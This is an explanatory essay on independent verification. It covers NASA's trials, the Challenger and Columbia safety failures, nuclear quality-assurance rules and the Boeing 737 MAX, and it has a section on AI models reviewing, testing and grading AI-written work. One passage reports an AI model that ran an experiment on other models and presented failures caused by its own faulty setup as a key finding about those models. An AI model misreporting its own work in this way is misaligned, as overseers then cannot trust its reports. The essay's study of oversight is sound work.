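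Littlewood and colleagues think that deliberate differences are more likely to bring real gains when people are looking for faults than when they are writing separate versions of a program, and that overlap is easier to measure in fault-finding. A company could start by recording which faults its developers and its assessor each found, or which faults two AI models each found when checking the same code. That would not reveal the faults that both missed, so the company would also need to plant known faults or wait for users to report new ones.

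### Trials of independent verification

The case for technical independence so far rests on a mathematical model and an experiment with programs. Direct evidence about independent verification is more limited, and much of it comes from people who already used the method. Air Force representatives told the National Academies committee that independent teams had found errors others would have overlooked, and that the mere presence of a capable team made developers more careful.

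*Evaluating the effectiveness of independent verification and validation* (Arthur, Gröner and colleagues, 1999) describes the trial in which the group with an independent team found errors a phase earlier and removed them with half the effort. NASA's Langley Research Center funded the trial, which tested a US Army method. According to Arthur and Nance, the group with the independent team also produced much better documentation and more correct software, and its development process varied less, by a statistically significant margin.

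When a study compares only one group on each side, many measurements can establish a statistically significant difference between the two groups, but not what caused it.

NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory had obtained a much less favourable result in the early 1980s. In *Methodology Evaluation*, Page compared two projects that had an independent team with two similar earlier projects that had none. All four produced ground software for satellites. The independent team, which averaged about one full-time person, checked the requirements and design and ran its own system tests. It reported every problem it found but did not fix any of them.

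Only one of Page's seven measures clearly improved. Requirements errors fell by 84% to 90% as a share of all recorded errors. Complicated design errors did not become less common. The share of errors found after acceptance testing began fell only slightly, from 18% and 23% on the earlier projects to 16% and 18%. Once in use, the software from both projects had more errors per thousand lines than the average for its type.

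The two projects also cost about 85% more per line of code than the earlier pair. The independent team's work came to 16% to 18% of the development effort, which is consistent with an estimate in Arthur and Nance that independent checking adds 10% to 18% to costs. But the developers also became less productive, partly because they had to deal with the independent team. Counting only the assessors' time can therefore greatly underestimate the cost. *A practical experience with independent verification and validation*, a later paper from the laboratory, also concluded that the method had improved neither the process nor the product.

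This trial was no more rigorous than the favourable one. Four projects are too few to rule out ordinary variation, and the new software had been in maintenance for only five or six months. The laboratory did not record errors found during design, so it had to infer that the team was catching requirements errors early. The laboratory was also using the method for the first time, and Page admitted to many mistakes. The independent team had limited independence because it came from another part of Computer Sciences Corporation, the contractor that developed the software. Page worked there too. Since the company supplied both the developers and the checkers, it is hard to say which result it would have preferred.

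The two trials' results do agree on requirements. Arthur and colleagues found that the independent team helped to catch ambiguous statements in the requirements and design, and in Page's trial requirements errors fell sharply. The Space Station case fits this pattern. An outsider has to work out what the requirements mean before she can test anything, so she notices gaps that their authors fill in from memory. But neither trial isolates the effect of technical independence. Page's earlier projects had no extra checking team, so the improvement may have come from the additional work rather than from the team's independence.

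*A Case Study of IV&V Cost Effectiveness* (Neal, McCaugherty and colleagues, 1997), a study for NASA, tried to estimate how much money independent checking saved on software for Space Shuttle launch days. One of the researchers worked for Intermetrics, a firm that NASA had hired to check the Shuttle's software independently, so his employer had an interest in the answer. Easterbrook, who worked at NASA's own centre for independent verification, wrote in 1996 that such studies seemed to show that independent checking paid for itself several times over, but he also called them "fraught with methodological difficulties".

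The return on an independent team is hard to estimate because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Page quotes a rule of thumb that the cost of correcting an error roughly doubles with each phase of development. On that rule, a requirements error that takes one day to correct immediately would take up to two days during design, and 16 to 32 days once the software is in use. The independent team therefore saves at most a day if the designers would have noticed the error anyway, but up to a month if only users would have noticed it. Researchers have to guess who would have noticed it, and their guess can largely determine the estimated return.

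The return also depends on when checking begins. Arthur and Nance cite a 1981 study by Radatz in which independent checking recovered 20% to 28% of its cost when it started with coding, and 92% to 180% when it started with the requirements.

On the Shuttle, independent checking was easy to justify without a precise estimate of the savings. Easterbrook put its cost at about $3.2 million a year and the cost of replacing a Shuttle at $2 billion. Even without counting the lives of the crew, the checking would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of losing a Shuttle by about one in 600. Page's satellite projects had much less at stake. They typically took about eight staff-years, and he expected independent checking to become worth its cost at around ten to twelve staff-years.

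## AI models that check AI-written work

An AI model can review a program in minutes, so a second check no longer has to add months of staff time to a project. Models now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. They also review code, write tests for it and grade the work of other models. But a quick check is of little use if the checker makes the same mistakes as the author, and the same model may do both jobs.

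### What separates one model from another

The IEEE wrote its definition of technical independence for people, but its requirements make sense for AI models too. Suppose the pump company has a model write its software. The easiest check is to ask the same model, in the same conversation, whether the code is right. This check has almost no technical independence, because the model wrote the code and its earlier interpretation of the problem is still in its context. In a new conversation, the model has no record of writing the code and can read the specification afresh, but it still has the same training and so the same gaps in its knowledge.

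Even a separate model from the same company may share a base model or similar training data with the model it checks. A model from another company probably shares less, although both were likely trained on much of the same public text. A human reviewer has a very different background from any model, but if she first reads the model's explanation of why its code is correct, she may adopt its interpretation of the problem instead of forming her own.

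### Measuring shared mistakes

Two accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are usually right, so researchers have to separate shared mistakes from shared success. Suppose two models each answer 900 out of 1,000 questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on about 810 questions and both wrong on about 10, so their results would match on 820. Now suppose that both are actually wrong on 70. Both are then right on 870, and their results match on 940. A measure called error consistency divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

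similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, that is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. A value of 0 means the models' mistakes overlap only as much as chance would produce, and 1 means the models are right and wrong on exactly the same questions.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, noticed that error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement. The difference matters when one model checks another's work, because two different wrong answers at least reveal a problem. Their own measure counts only identical answers as agreement. If the questions have four options and the two models choose the same wrong one on 42 of the 70 shared failures, observed agreement drops to 0.912, chance agreement to about 0.813 and similarity to about 0.53. The full measure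 also uses the probability each model assigns to every option. If two models are split 51 to 49 in opposite directions on a two-option question, their top answers differ, but the full measure counts them as agreeing about half the time.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

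Models from different companies were only modestly less likely to give the same wrong answer. On the smaller leaderboard, models from the same company did so about 2 percentage points more often than comparable models from different companies. On the larger one, a shared company added about 7 points and a shared base architecture about 8 more, but typical pairs with neither in common still gave the same wrong answer on about 40% of the questions they both missed. For a Google model and one from the company Writer, the figure was 99.87%, even though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

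Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more mistakes in common, even after controlling for company and architecture. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. This is a problem for companies that want to use their best models as checkers. Errors in the tests' official answers may explain some of the similarity. When an official answer is wrong, two models that know the right answer will seem to share a mistake, and such questions probably account for a larger share of a strong model's apparent errors than a weak one's.

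Kim and colleagues found a similar overlap on a task with no answer key, so bad answer keys can't explain all of it. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and they tended to depart from human ratings in the same direction on the same cases. Both studies date from 2025 and neither involved code review, so their percentages can't be applied directly to today's models checking software. The studies still undermine the assumption that a different company's model will make different mistakes.

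### Models that grade other models

Shared mistakes distort the scores that AI graders give. Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge, with its answers as the answer key for marking other models. A model that made the same mistake as the judge still got the mark, so models weaker than the judge scored too high, especially if they came from the judge's company. Models stronger than the judge lost marks for correctly answering questions that the judge had got wrong.

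Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions. The judges had no answer key. One judge, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family, accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a larger Llama model made by Meta. But the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, which the researchers scored against known answers. It got 51% right, and the small Qwen model got 41%.

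All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, which tends to rise with similarity, the correlation between similarity and score shrank but remained between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. It was generally weaker for the larger judges. A company that bars a model from grading its own answers, as some leaderboards do, therefore removes only the most obvious case of this bias.

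Self-preference, an AI judge's tendency to favour its own output, is harder to demonstrate than it seems. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that many earlier measurements did not separate bias from quality. A strong model that judges its own answers against a much weaker model's may correctly choose its own every time.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) addresses much of this objection by comparing how different AI judges ranked the same medical answer. Each judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Judges favoured answers from their own model family by about the same amount, which is a reason not to treat a sibling model as a neutral grader.

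The judges showed the bias even without knowing who had written what, and revealing the authors' names reduced it by about 8%. Labels may matter more elsewhere, since *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that they can bias judges in either direction. A judge may also recognize its own style. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), self-preference on a coding benchmark was stronger when the judge correctly identified an output as its own.

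More structured grading doesn't seem to solve the problem either. In the medical study, removing the scoring rubric did not weaken the bias, and the paper cites work by Pombal and colleagues in which self-preference persisted even with fully objective rubrics.

The research group Epoch AI has compared AI output with human work by giving models tasks from its own office and marking the results as it would an employee's. Its first round used six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra gave the models too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models, not as a flaw in its own setup. Hong (2026) describes a later round in *How good are Fable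 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, in which Epoch tested six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met its standard for employees.

### When one model writes the code and the tests

Suppose the pump's specification reads, "The pump must give no more than six doses a day." The doctor who asked for this meant six doses in any 24-hour period. A model takes "day" to mean a calendar day and writes a program that resets its count at midnight.

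The same model then writes the tests. One test requests seven doses on Monday and checks that the pump refuses the seventh. Another requests a dose just after midnight on Tuesday and checks that the pump gives it. The program passes both tests, but a patient could receive six doses between 11 p.m. and midnight and six more in the following hour. If someone later corrects the program, the second test will fail and the correction will look like a fault.

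The model can make this mistake in two ways. If it sees the program when it writes the tests, it can copy the midnight reset from the code. If it sees only the specification, it may misread "day" the same way again. Suppose it chooses the calendar reading 80% of the time. Tests written from the specification alone would then have a one in five chance of exposing the fault, while tests copied from the program would have almost none.

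Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how seeing the code affects the tests a model writes. They had five models each write ten solutions to each of a set of programming tasks from three benchmarks. For each task, they kept the faulty program that failed the fewest of the benchmark's own tests, provided it failed no more than half. The model that had written the program then wrote new tests for it. A test counted as catching the fault only if the faulty program failed it and a correct program passed.

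The models caught about 14% of the faults when they wrote tests in the same conversation as the faulty code, and about 25% when they started a new conversation and saw only the task description. All five models did better without the code. They did barely better with both the description and the code than with the code alone, so they seem to have relied on the code once they could see it.

Asking the models to reason step by step or to check their own tests did not close the gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when prompted to verify its work and 4,374 when it worked from the descriptions alone, yet the smaller set caught more faults. Most of the test suites ran more than 95% of the lines in the programs. The number of tests and the amount of code they ran were poor indicators of how well they caught faults.

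The likely cause is that the tests checked for the wrong results. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes models treating the behaviour of faulty code as intended and writing tests that require it. Models can also get the expected result wrong when the code is sound. *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) reports that many AI-written tests failed on programs from a standard benchmark because they checked for the wrong behaviour.

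Writing tests from the specification before the code therefore improves testing with little extra effort, but the models in the experiment still missed about three quarters of the faults. The faults were deliberately difficult, and several of the models were small and inexpensive, so stronger models may do better. Each model tested only its own programs, so the experiment doesn't show how much testing by a different model would have helped.

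Working from the description alone still helped when the researchers made the descriptions vaguer. On one benchmark, tests based on the vaguer descriptions caught about 11 to 14 percentage points more faults than tests based on the original description and the code. But that benchmark consisted mostly of basic programming exercises, where a model can often guess what a vague description requires. In the doctor's case, only she can say which meaning of "day" she had in mind.

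### Other ways to make the checker more independent

Using a different model family should help if the families tend to make different mistakes. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and colleagues, 2026) examined 86,726 faulty pieces of code from seven models in four programming languages and found that the types of error varied strongly between models. This supports mixing families only indirectly, because all the faults in the study stopped the code from compiling or caused an error while it ran. Such faults would usually be found without a reviewer, unlike the midnight reset, which produces no error message.

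Using separate agents to do and check the work may also help. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes agents that carry out freelance projects and tend to overrate their own results. The Center added a critic agent that opened the files and compared them with the client's brief. The first agent then revised its work until the critic approved it or the money ran out. The Center reports that this improved the results but gives no figures.

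A company can measure its AI checkers against human-written tests and human grades. The Center normally has people decide whether an AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. It also built an AI judge and adjusted it until the judge's pass rate on four older models roughly matched the human graders' 3.3%. But the judge passed far too many projects from two newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while the human graders passed 6.25% and 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a company could use it to see which model had improved, but not to decide whether a model's work was good enough.

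The Center thinks the judge failed because it had the same weaknesses as the models it was grading. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A grader has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI agents are still poor at operating 3D software. The judge's errors on newer models also show that checking it once against human grades isn't enough. Kim and colleagues recommend using known correct answers to measure the error for each combination of judge and model.

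People can write tests before they see any AI-written code, and they can ask the doctor what "day" means, but their tests also have gaps. Konstantinou and colleagues used the benchmarks' ready-made tests to identify faulty programs, so they would have counted a faulty program as correct if those tests missed its fault. Knight and Leveson had the same problem with their reference program.

Formal proof removes the need to trust a second model's opinion. A person or a model writes the requirement in a mathematical language, and a model supplies a proof that the program meets it. A separate program, small enough for experts to inspect thoroughly, then checks every step of the proof. It applies fixed rules of logic and rejects any step that doesn't follow, so it doesn't matter whether the same AI wrote the code and the proof.

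People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses what they meant. OpenAI's AI produced a computer-checked proof of a result in Yang–Mills theory, a part of particle physics. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists appointed by the company reviewed and affirmed the formal version. A model could prove that the pump's software never gives more than six doses between one midnight and the next. The proof would be valid, but the patient could still receive twelve doses in two hours, six before midnight and six after.

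## Managerial independence: who sets the tests and who hears the results

The pump tester found the repeated dose, but the fault could still have reached hospitals because her manager controlled what she tested and wrote the summary that the directors read. Managerial independence takes both powers away from the people responsible for the release.

### What managerial independence requires

Under the National Academies committee's definition, the assessor must work outside both the contractor that writes the software and the office that manages the project. She decides for herself which parts of the system to examine, which techniques to use, when to do the work within the project's overall schedule, and which technical problems to pursue. The committee added that, for the best results, she should present her findings to the developers and senior management at the same time.

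A manager who keeps any of these powers can weaken a check without forbidding it. He can omit power cuts from the list of subjects, or let the tester read the code that handles them but not unplug a real pump. He can schedule her test for the week after the release. If she finds the repeated dose anyway, he can tell her to log it and move on.

Under the simultaneous reporting rule, the tester reports a finding to the developers and the directors at the same time. If the developers hear first, they can argue over the wording until the directors receive something milder. Telling the directors first delays the repair, and the tester may pass on a mistake that the developers could have quickly corrected. She can still ask the developers whether she has misread a log, as long as they don't get to decide whether she reports the finding.

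A separate employer doesn't guarantee these freedoms. Intermetrics, which checked the Shuttle's software for NASA, reported to the agency at the same level as the contractors that wrote the software. It concentrated on the software for ascent and descent. According to the committee, it occasionally looked at other parts, but only after the programme had identified them as a pressing issue. The programme therefore had a lot of influence over what Intermetrics checked. The Air Force and Navy sometimes avoided this by having the checking contractor report to a group completely outside the programme.

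### Challenger and the silent safety staff

On 28 January 1986, the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to close a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, and hot gas escaped through it. The fault was mechanical, but the investigators' findings about who reported to whom apply equally to software.

The 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) has a chapter called "The Silent Safety Program" about NASA's safety staff, whom no witness had mentioned in many hours of testimony. On the night before the launch, NASA held a teleconference with Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, about whether it was too cold to fly. Nobody thought to invite a safety representative, and there was none on the team that made the key decisions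 during the countdown.

Much of the safety staff worked for the people they were supposed to check. At the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, the head of reliability and quality assurance answered to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of Shuttle hardware. At the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, most safety groups answered to supervisors responsible for preparing the Shuttle for flight. NASA's chief engineer in Washington was responsible for safety overall and had a staff of 20. One staff member spent a quarter of their time on the Shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

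Reports of problems also did not reliably reach senior managers. Until 1983, Marshall and the other project offices had to report every problem with flight-critical hardware to the Shuttle programme's managers at the Johnson Space Center in Houston. NASA then required them to report only problems with shared hardware and with the physical connections between components. In 1984 and 1985, Marshall sent none of its monthly problem reports to the programme's managers. The only copy sent to Johnson went to an engineer in the flight control division.

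The officials who approved the launch therefore didn't know about the recent trouble with the O-rings. They also didn't know that Thiokol had first advised in writing against launching below 53°F, or that its engineers still objected after their managers withdrew this advice. In *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, another chapter of the report, the Commission judged it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. As the joint's faults grew more serious over the years, NASA had played them down in briefings and reports to management, according to *An Accident Rooted in History*.

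Besides lacking independence, Marshall's safety office had been losing staff as the number of flights rose. During the first nine Shuttle flights, NASA found damage to the O-rings in the boosters' main joints, or gas leaking past them, only once. It happened on more than half of the next sixteen, which ended with Challenger's last flight. Marshall's own quality director, Wiley Bunn, admitted to the Rogers Commission that his staff had the figures but had never put them together. "Had we done that," he said, "the data just jumps off the page at you." A larger staff might have noticed the trend even under the same boss, and independence alone might not have been enough.

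Johnson's director of safety proposed the 1983 cut in reporting, to streamline the system. A separate reporting line is of little use if the safety director who receives the reports stops asking for them.

### Columbia and the independent technical authority

The Rogers Commission recommended a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator and have direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. NASA opened the office in July 1986 but did not give its head that authority. Safety staff at the agency's centres continued to depend on the programmes they checked, including for their funding.

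Later reviewers found the same weakness. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, concluded that NASA still had no independent and effective safety organisation. In 1999 a team that studied the Shuttle also found that the safety staff were not independent enough. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) recounts this history in its report on the loss of a second Shuttle.

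The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven people on board. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing. Engineers assessing the damage asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but the Shuttle programme's managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the crew was in danger without those pictures. Their briefing took 40 minutes, but the managers in charge of the mission heard a three-minute version.

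Safety staff attended these meetings, an improvement on 1986, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found them "largely silent". It blamed their silence on a lack of resources and expertise independent of the Shuttle programme. A safety officer could either endorse the programme's analysis or dispute it in committee with people who almost always had more information.

The Board also found that the head of the Shuttle division in Johnson's safety office represented the centre, the Shuttle programme and NASA headquarters at critical points in the safety process. He organised a safety review for headquarters before each launch and advised the programme's own safety manager, so he was expected to independently assess his own activities.

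Ten years earlier, the National Academies committee had judged the same office managerially independent because of its reporting line. The dual role may have been less developed then, since the Board wrote that people came to accept it over the years. But in 2003, anyone who looked only at the office's place in the hierarchy would have missed the conflict.

Besides wanting a stronger safety office, the Board objected that the programme's managers could decide when to exempt the Shuttle from its technical requirements. NASA listed 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the orbiter and kill its crew. It had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, allowing the Shuttle to fly even though those items did not meet the usual requirements. More than 36% of these waivers had gone unreviewed for ten years.

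The Board therefore recommended an independent technical authority. It would set the technical requirements, grant all waivers, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each Shuttle was ready to launch, with no responsibility for schedule or cost. Board member Stephen Turcotte said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins" (Warwick, FlightGlobal). The Board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have direct authority over all Shuttle safety staff.

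The Board took this design partly from the US Navy. In the Navy's submarine safety programme, project managers cannot relax a requirement unless two separate bodies agree, one with final authority over technical requirements and one that verifies compliance. The Navy's nuclear propulsion programme had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident.

The Board also pointed to the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently verifies rockets for the Air Force. Launches it was involved in failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. These comparisons are suggestive at best. Naval reactors and submarines differ from spacecraft, military and commercial launches may have used different rockets, and the failure rates came from a briefing at a forum linked to the Aerospace Corporation. The Navy also had unusually rigorous training, so reporting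 lines alone can't explain its record.

The Board predicted that people inside NASA would resist its changes. But NASA accepted the principle, and *Organizational Structure*, part of its own follow-up to the accident, called for systematic checks and balances across the agency. By the time the Shuttle flew again in July 2005, the chief engineer held the new technical authority. NASA later divided this authority into separate lines for engineering, safety and health, which run alongside the management line responsible for cost and schedule.

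The Shuttle flew 22 more missions without losing a crew before it retired in 2011. That record is too short to show that the new arrangement worked, because NASA also flew 87 missions without losing a crew between the two accidents, under the arrangement that the Board condemned.

### The nuclear rule on cost and schedule

Nuclear regulators in the United States required something similar long before Columbia. Appendix B to part 50 of the federal energy regulations has governed quality assurance at nuclear power plants since 1970. Its first criterion requires that the people who check the work have enough authority and freedom to identify problems, recommend solutions and verify that someone has carried them out. They must also report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations", as quoted in Nuclear Regulatory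 Commission slides (NRC, 2009).

The rule allows a quality inspector to work for the company that is building the plant, as long as she reports to someone senior enough to put safety ahead of the deadline. The words "when opposed to" limit the requirement to cases where safety and schedule conflict, which they often don't. An inspector may help plan the work around a delivery date, but the person who wants to meet that date cannot make the final decision on whether a weld is sound.

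The Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality Assurance Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants and Fuel Reprocessing Plants* also requires a company to describe its quality assurance programme when it applies for permission to build, so the regulator can object to the arrangement before the inspectors have found anything inconvenient.

The word "sufficient" is the weakness, because it leaves a great deal to the regulator's judgement and to what happens on site. The Zimmer plant in Ohio was subject to Appendix B throughout its construction, yet in 1981 the NRC proposed fining its owner $200,000 for quality assurance failures that included the harassment of inspectors. The owners gave up on nuclear power in 1984, when the plant was nearly complete, and converted it to burn coal.

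Other nuclear rules are more specific. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality Assurance Requirements*, which covers the Energy Department's nuclear facilities, calls for independent assessors to have "freedom from line management" and to know the field they assess. The industry standard NQA-1 adds a power that Appendix B's first criterion doesn't spell out. In the wording reproduced by EFCOG, a group of Energy Department contractors, quality staff must be able to ensure that further processing, delivery, installation and use of a defective item are controlled until someone has properly dealt with the defect.

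In July 2026 the NRC proposed Appendix T, an optional alternative to Appendix B for companies that meet certain conditions. Appendix B would remain for everyone else. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* describes Appendix T as a way to match the amount of quality assurance to the risk each part of a plant poses. Appendix T would also let the NRC stop overseeing some suppliers. The summary of the proposal doesn't discuss reporting lines. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC's chairman hoped to give the commissioners a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

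### The power to stop a release

The National Academies committee's definition of managerial independence doesn't include the power to stop a release. An assessor can choose her own tests and report freely to the directors, and the company can still ship the pump.

A task force that advised NASA in 2002, the year before Columbia's loss, thought this was inadequate. It proposed that an independent safety body hold one of three "keys" needed to certify a Shuttle for flight. NASA and its main contractor would hold the other two, so the safety body could prevent any launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board agreed that the independent body should be able to halt preparations for a flight, though it didn't consider the three-key system perfect.

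There are reasonable arguments against letting an assessor block a release. She would face much of the pressure that used to fall on the project's managers, and if every objection costs millions, she may start to object only in the worst cases. Her job is also to find faults, so she may not be the best person to weigh them against the harm of delay. If hospitals are short of pumps, keeping a slightly flawed one off the market could do more harm than releasing it with a warning.

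Much depends on whether the people with the power to stop work have an interest in continuing it. Before Challenger, Marshall had formally placed a "launch constraint" on six successive flights because of damage to the O-rings. In principle, the constraint blocked each flight until someone resolved or waived the problem. The manager of the booster project, which had an interest in launching, waived it every time, and Marshall did not tell the programme's managers at Johnson or the officials above them that the constraint existed.

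NASA handled a flight in July 2006 better. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching Discovery because foam might again break off the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the agency's administrator, heard their objections and decided to launch. The two men put their dissent on the record but did not appeal, partly because the crew could have taken shelter on the International Space Station if foam had damaged the Shuttle. Discovery returned safely, though that doesn't prove Griffin's decision was right.

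Griffin had his own reasons to hurry, since NASA needed to finish the space station before the Shuttle retired. But he had two advantages that the officials who launched Challenger lacked: he knew what his experts thought, and everyone knew that the decision was his.

An independent assessor doesn't need the power to stop a release if the person who receives her findings can stop it, isn't responsible for the release date and has to respond to them. If any of these conditions fails and the harm would be irreversible, her objection should hold the release by default. Someone senior to the project could still overrule her, but only in writing and with reasons. At the pump company, the directors would have to decide whether to release a pump that repeats doses. The release manager could argue his case to them but couldn't settle the matter by listing the fault as a known issue.

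### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing employees approved parts of the 737 MAX on the government's behalf. They could refuse to sign, but their employer wanted them to sign.

An airliner has too many components for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to examine them all, so the law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to check parts of the design and certify, on the agency's behalf, that they meet the rules. Under an older system, the FAA appointed these employees individually and they reported to it directly. Boeing began operating under a newer system in 2009, in which the company selected them and they reported to its own managers. Their role as Boeing staff, with colleagues and deadlines, could conflict with their role as representatives of the regulator.

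The software at the centre of the case was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat further forward, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. In the original design, it acted only when two different kinds of measurement indicated an extreme manoeuvre, and it could move the tail by at most about 0.6 degrees at a time.

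In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight. The system could now repeatedly move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees, based on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. On both flights, MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down and the aircraft crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people.

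The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its final report on the Boeing 737 MAX in September 2020. The committee had obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who acted for the FAA. Of those who replied, 39% said they had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, had also reported signs of undue pressure in October 2019.

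These figures concern how employees felt about their work in general, so they don't show that anyone pressed an engineer to approve MCAS. The committee's other findings come closer to showing this. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this test, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the agency. In 2013 Boeing staff discussed whether to describe MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and more pilot training. One of the employees authorised to act for the FAA agreed to the idea.

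Reporting lines can't explain everything that went wrong. Boeing's engineers assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds, and an independent assessor might have assumed the same. The FAA also had its own problems. The committee described a dispute over the protection of the MAX's rudder cables in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists. But people whose job was to represent the regulator knew important facts about MCAS and didn't pass them on, and a separate reporting line should make that kind of failure less likely.

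Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each employee whom a manufacturer of large aircraft newly proposes to act on the agency's behalf, and must assign its own advisers to these employees. They can speak to the FAA directly, and a supervisor who interferes with their work breaks the law. The FAA must also review a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond before delegating approval of certain new safety-critical features. The act gave these employees a stronger connection to the FAA, but they still work for the manufacturer.

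Later reviews suggest that this helped but did not solve the problem. In 2021 the FAA interviewed a small sample of the Boeing employees who acted on its behalf, and about a third described experiences that cast doubt on their independence. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the 2020 law reported that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation by reorganising the management of these employees. But the panel found that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and the rankings that determine who is laid off first.

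In September 2025, the FAA proposed about $3.1 million in penalties against Boeing for events between September 2023 and February 2024. Among other things, the agency said that a Boeing employee had pressed one of its authorised representatives to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the representative had already concluded that the aircraft did not comply with the applicable standards. The episode shows that the pressure continued after the 2020 law. It also shows that a representative identified a problem under pressure, and that the regulator found out and acted.

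### How to tell real independence from a box on a chart

A sceptic could conclude from these cases that reporting lines hardly matter. NASA created a new safety office after Challenger and still lost Columbia. A federal rule supported the inspectors at Zimmer, but some of their colleagues harassed them anyway. A company can quickly put its assessors in a separate unit on the organisation chart, but they may keep deferring to the same managers as before.

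The sceptic is right that a chart proves little, but in several of these cases the separation on paper had gaps that someone could have found in advance. The new head of safety at NASA had no direct authority over safety staff at the centres, and one man at Johnson worked for both sides. Outsiders can look for such gaps, and the following signs should be more informative than the chart.

Whoever sets an assessor's salary, writes her appraisal and decides on layoffs has power over her, even if the organisation chart shows her reporting to someone else. Boeing's reorganisation left this gap between formal reporting lines and actual power. It also helps to ask where former assessors work now, and whether those who delayed a release were promoted as often as those who didn't.

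An assessor's list of completed work shows whether she examines things nobody asked her to, and so how much choice she has in practice. If every item began as a request from the project, as much of Intermetrics's work outside ascent and descent seems to have, the project is choosing what she examines.

An auditor can check how serious findings reach the directors by taking the three worst from the past year and comparing the assessor's original words with what the directors received, and when. At Marshall, the distribution list alone would have shown that the problem reports weren't reaching the programme's managers. The same test would work for safety staff at an AI company, if the company let an outsider see the documents.

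A strict requirement means little if the project can grant its own waivers. An auditor can easily find out how many waivers there are, how old they are and who signed them. Thousands of waivers, many unreviewed for a decade, should have worried NASA before the Columbia accident.

If an assessor has never delayed a release, the products may have been good or she may have been timid. A few delays, or a few written decisions to overrule her, are better evidence that people take her objections seriously. A company shouldn't set a target for either, though, because an assessor could meet it by objecting to trivial faults.

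Before a release, managers can ask for evidence that the product is safe, or they can ask the assessor to prove that it is dangerous. Managers of the space shuttle Columbia's last flight asked engineers to prove danger, but refused them the pictures they needed to do so. An assessor who has to prove danger can lose the argument even if she is free to report to anyone.

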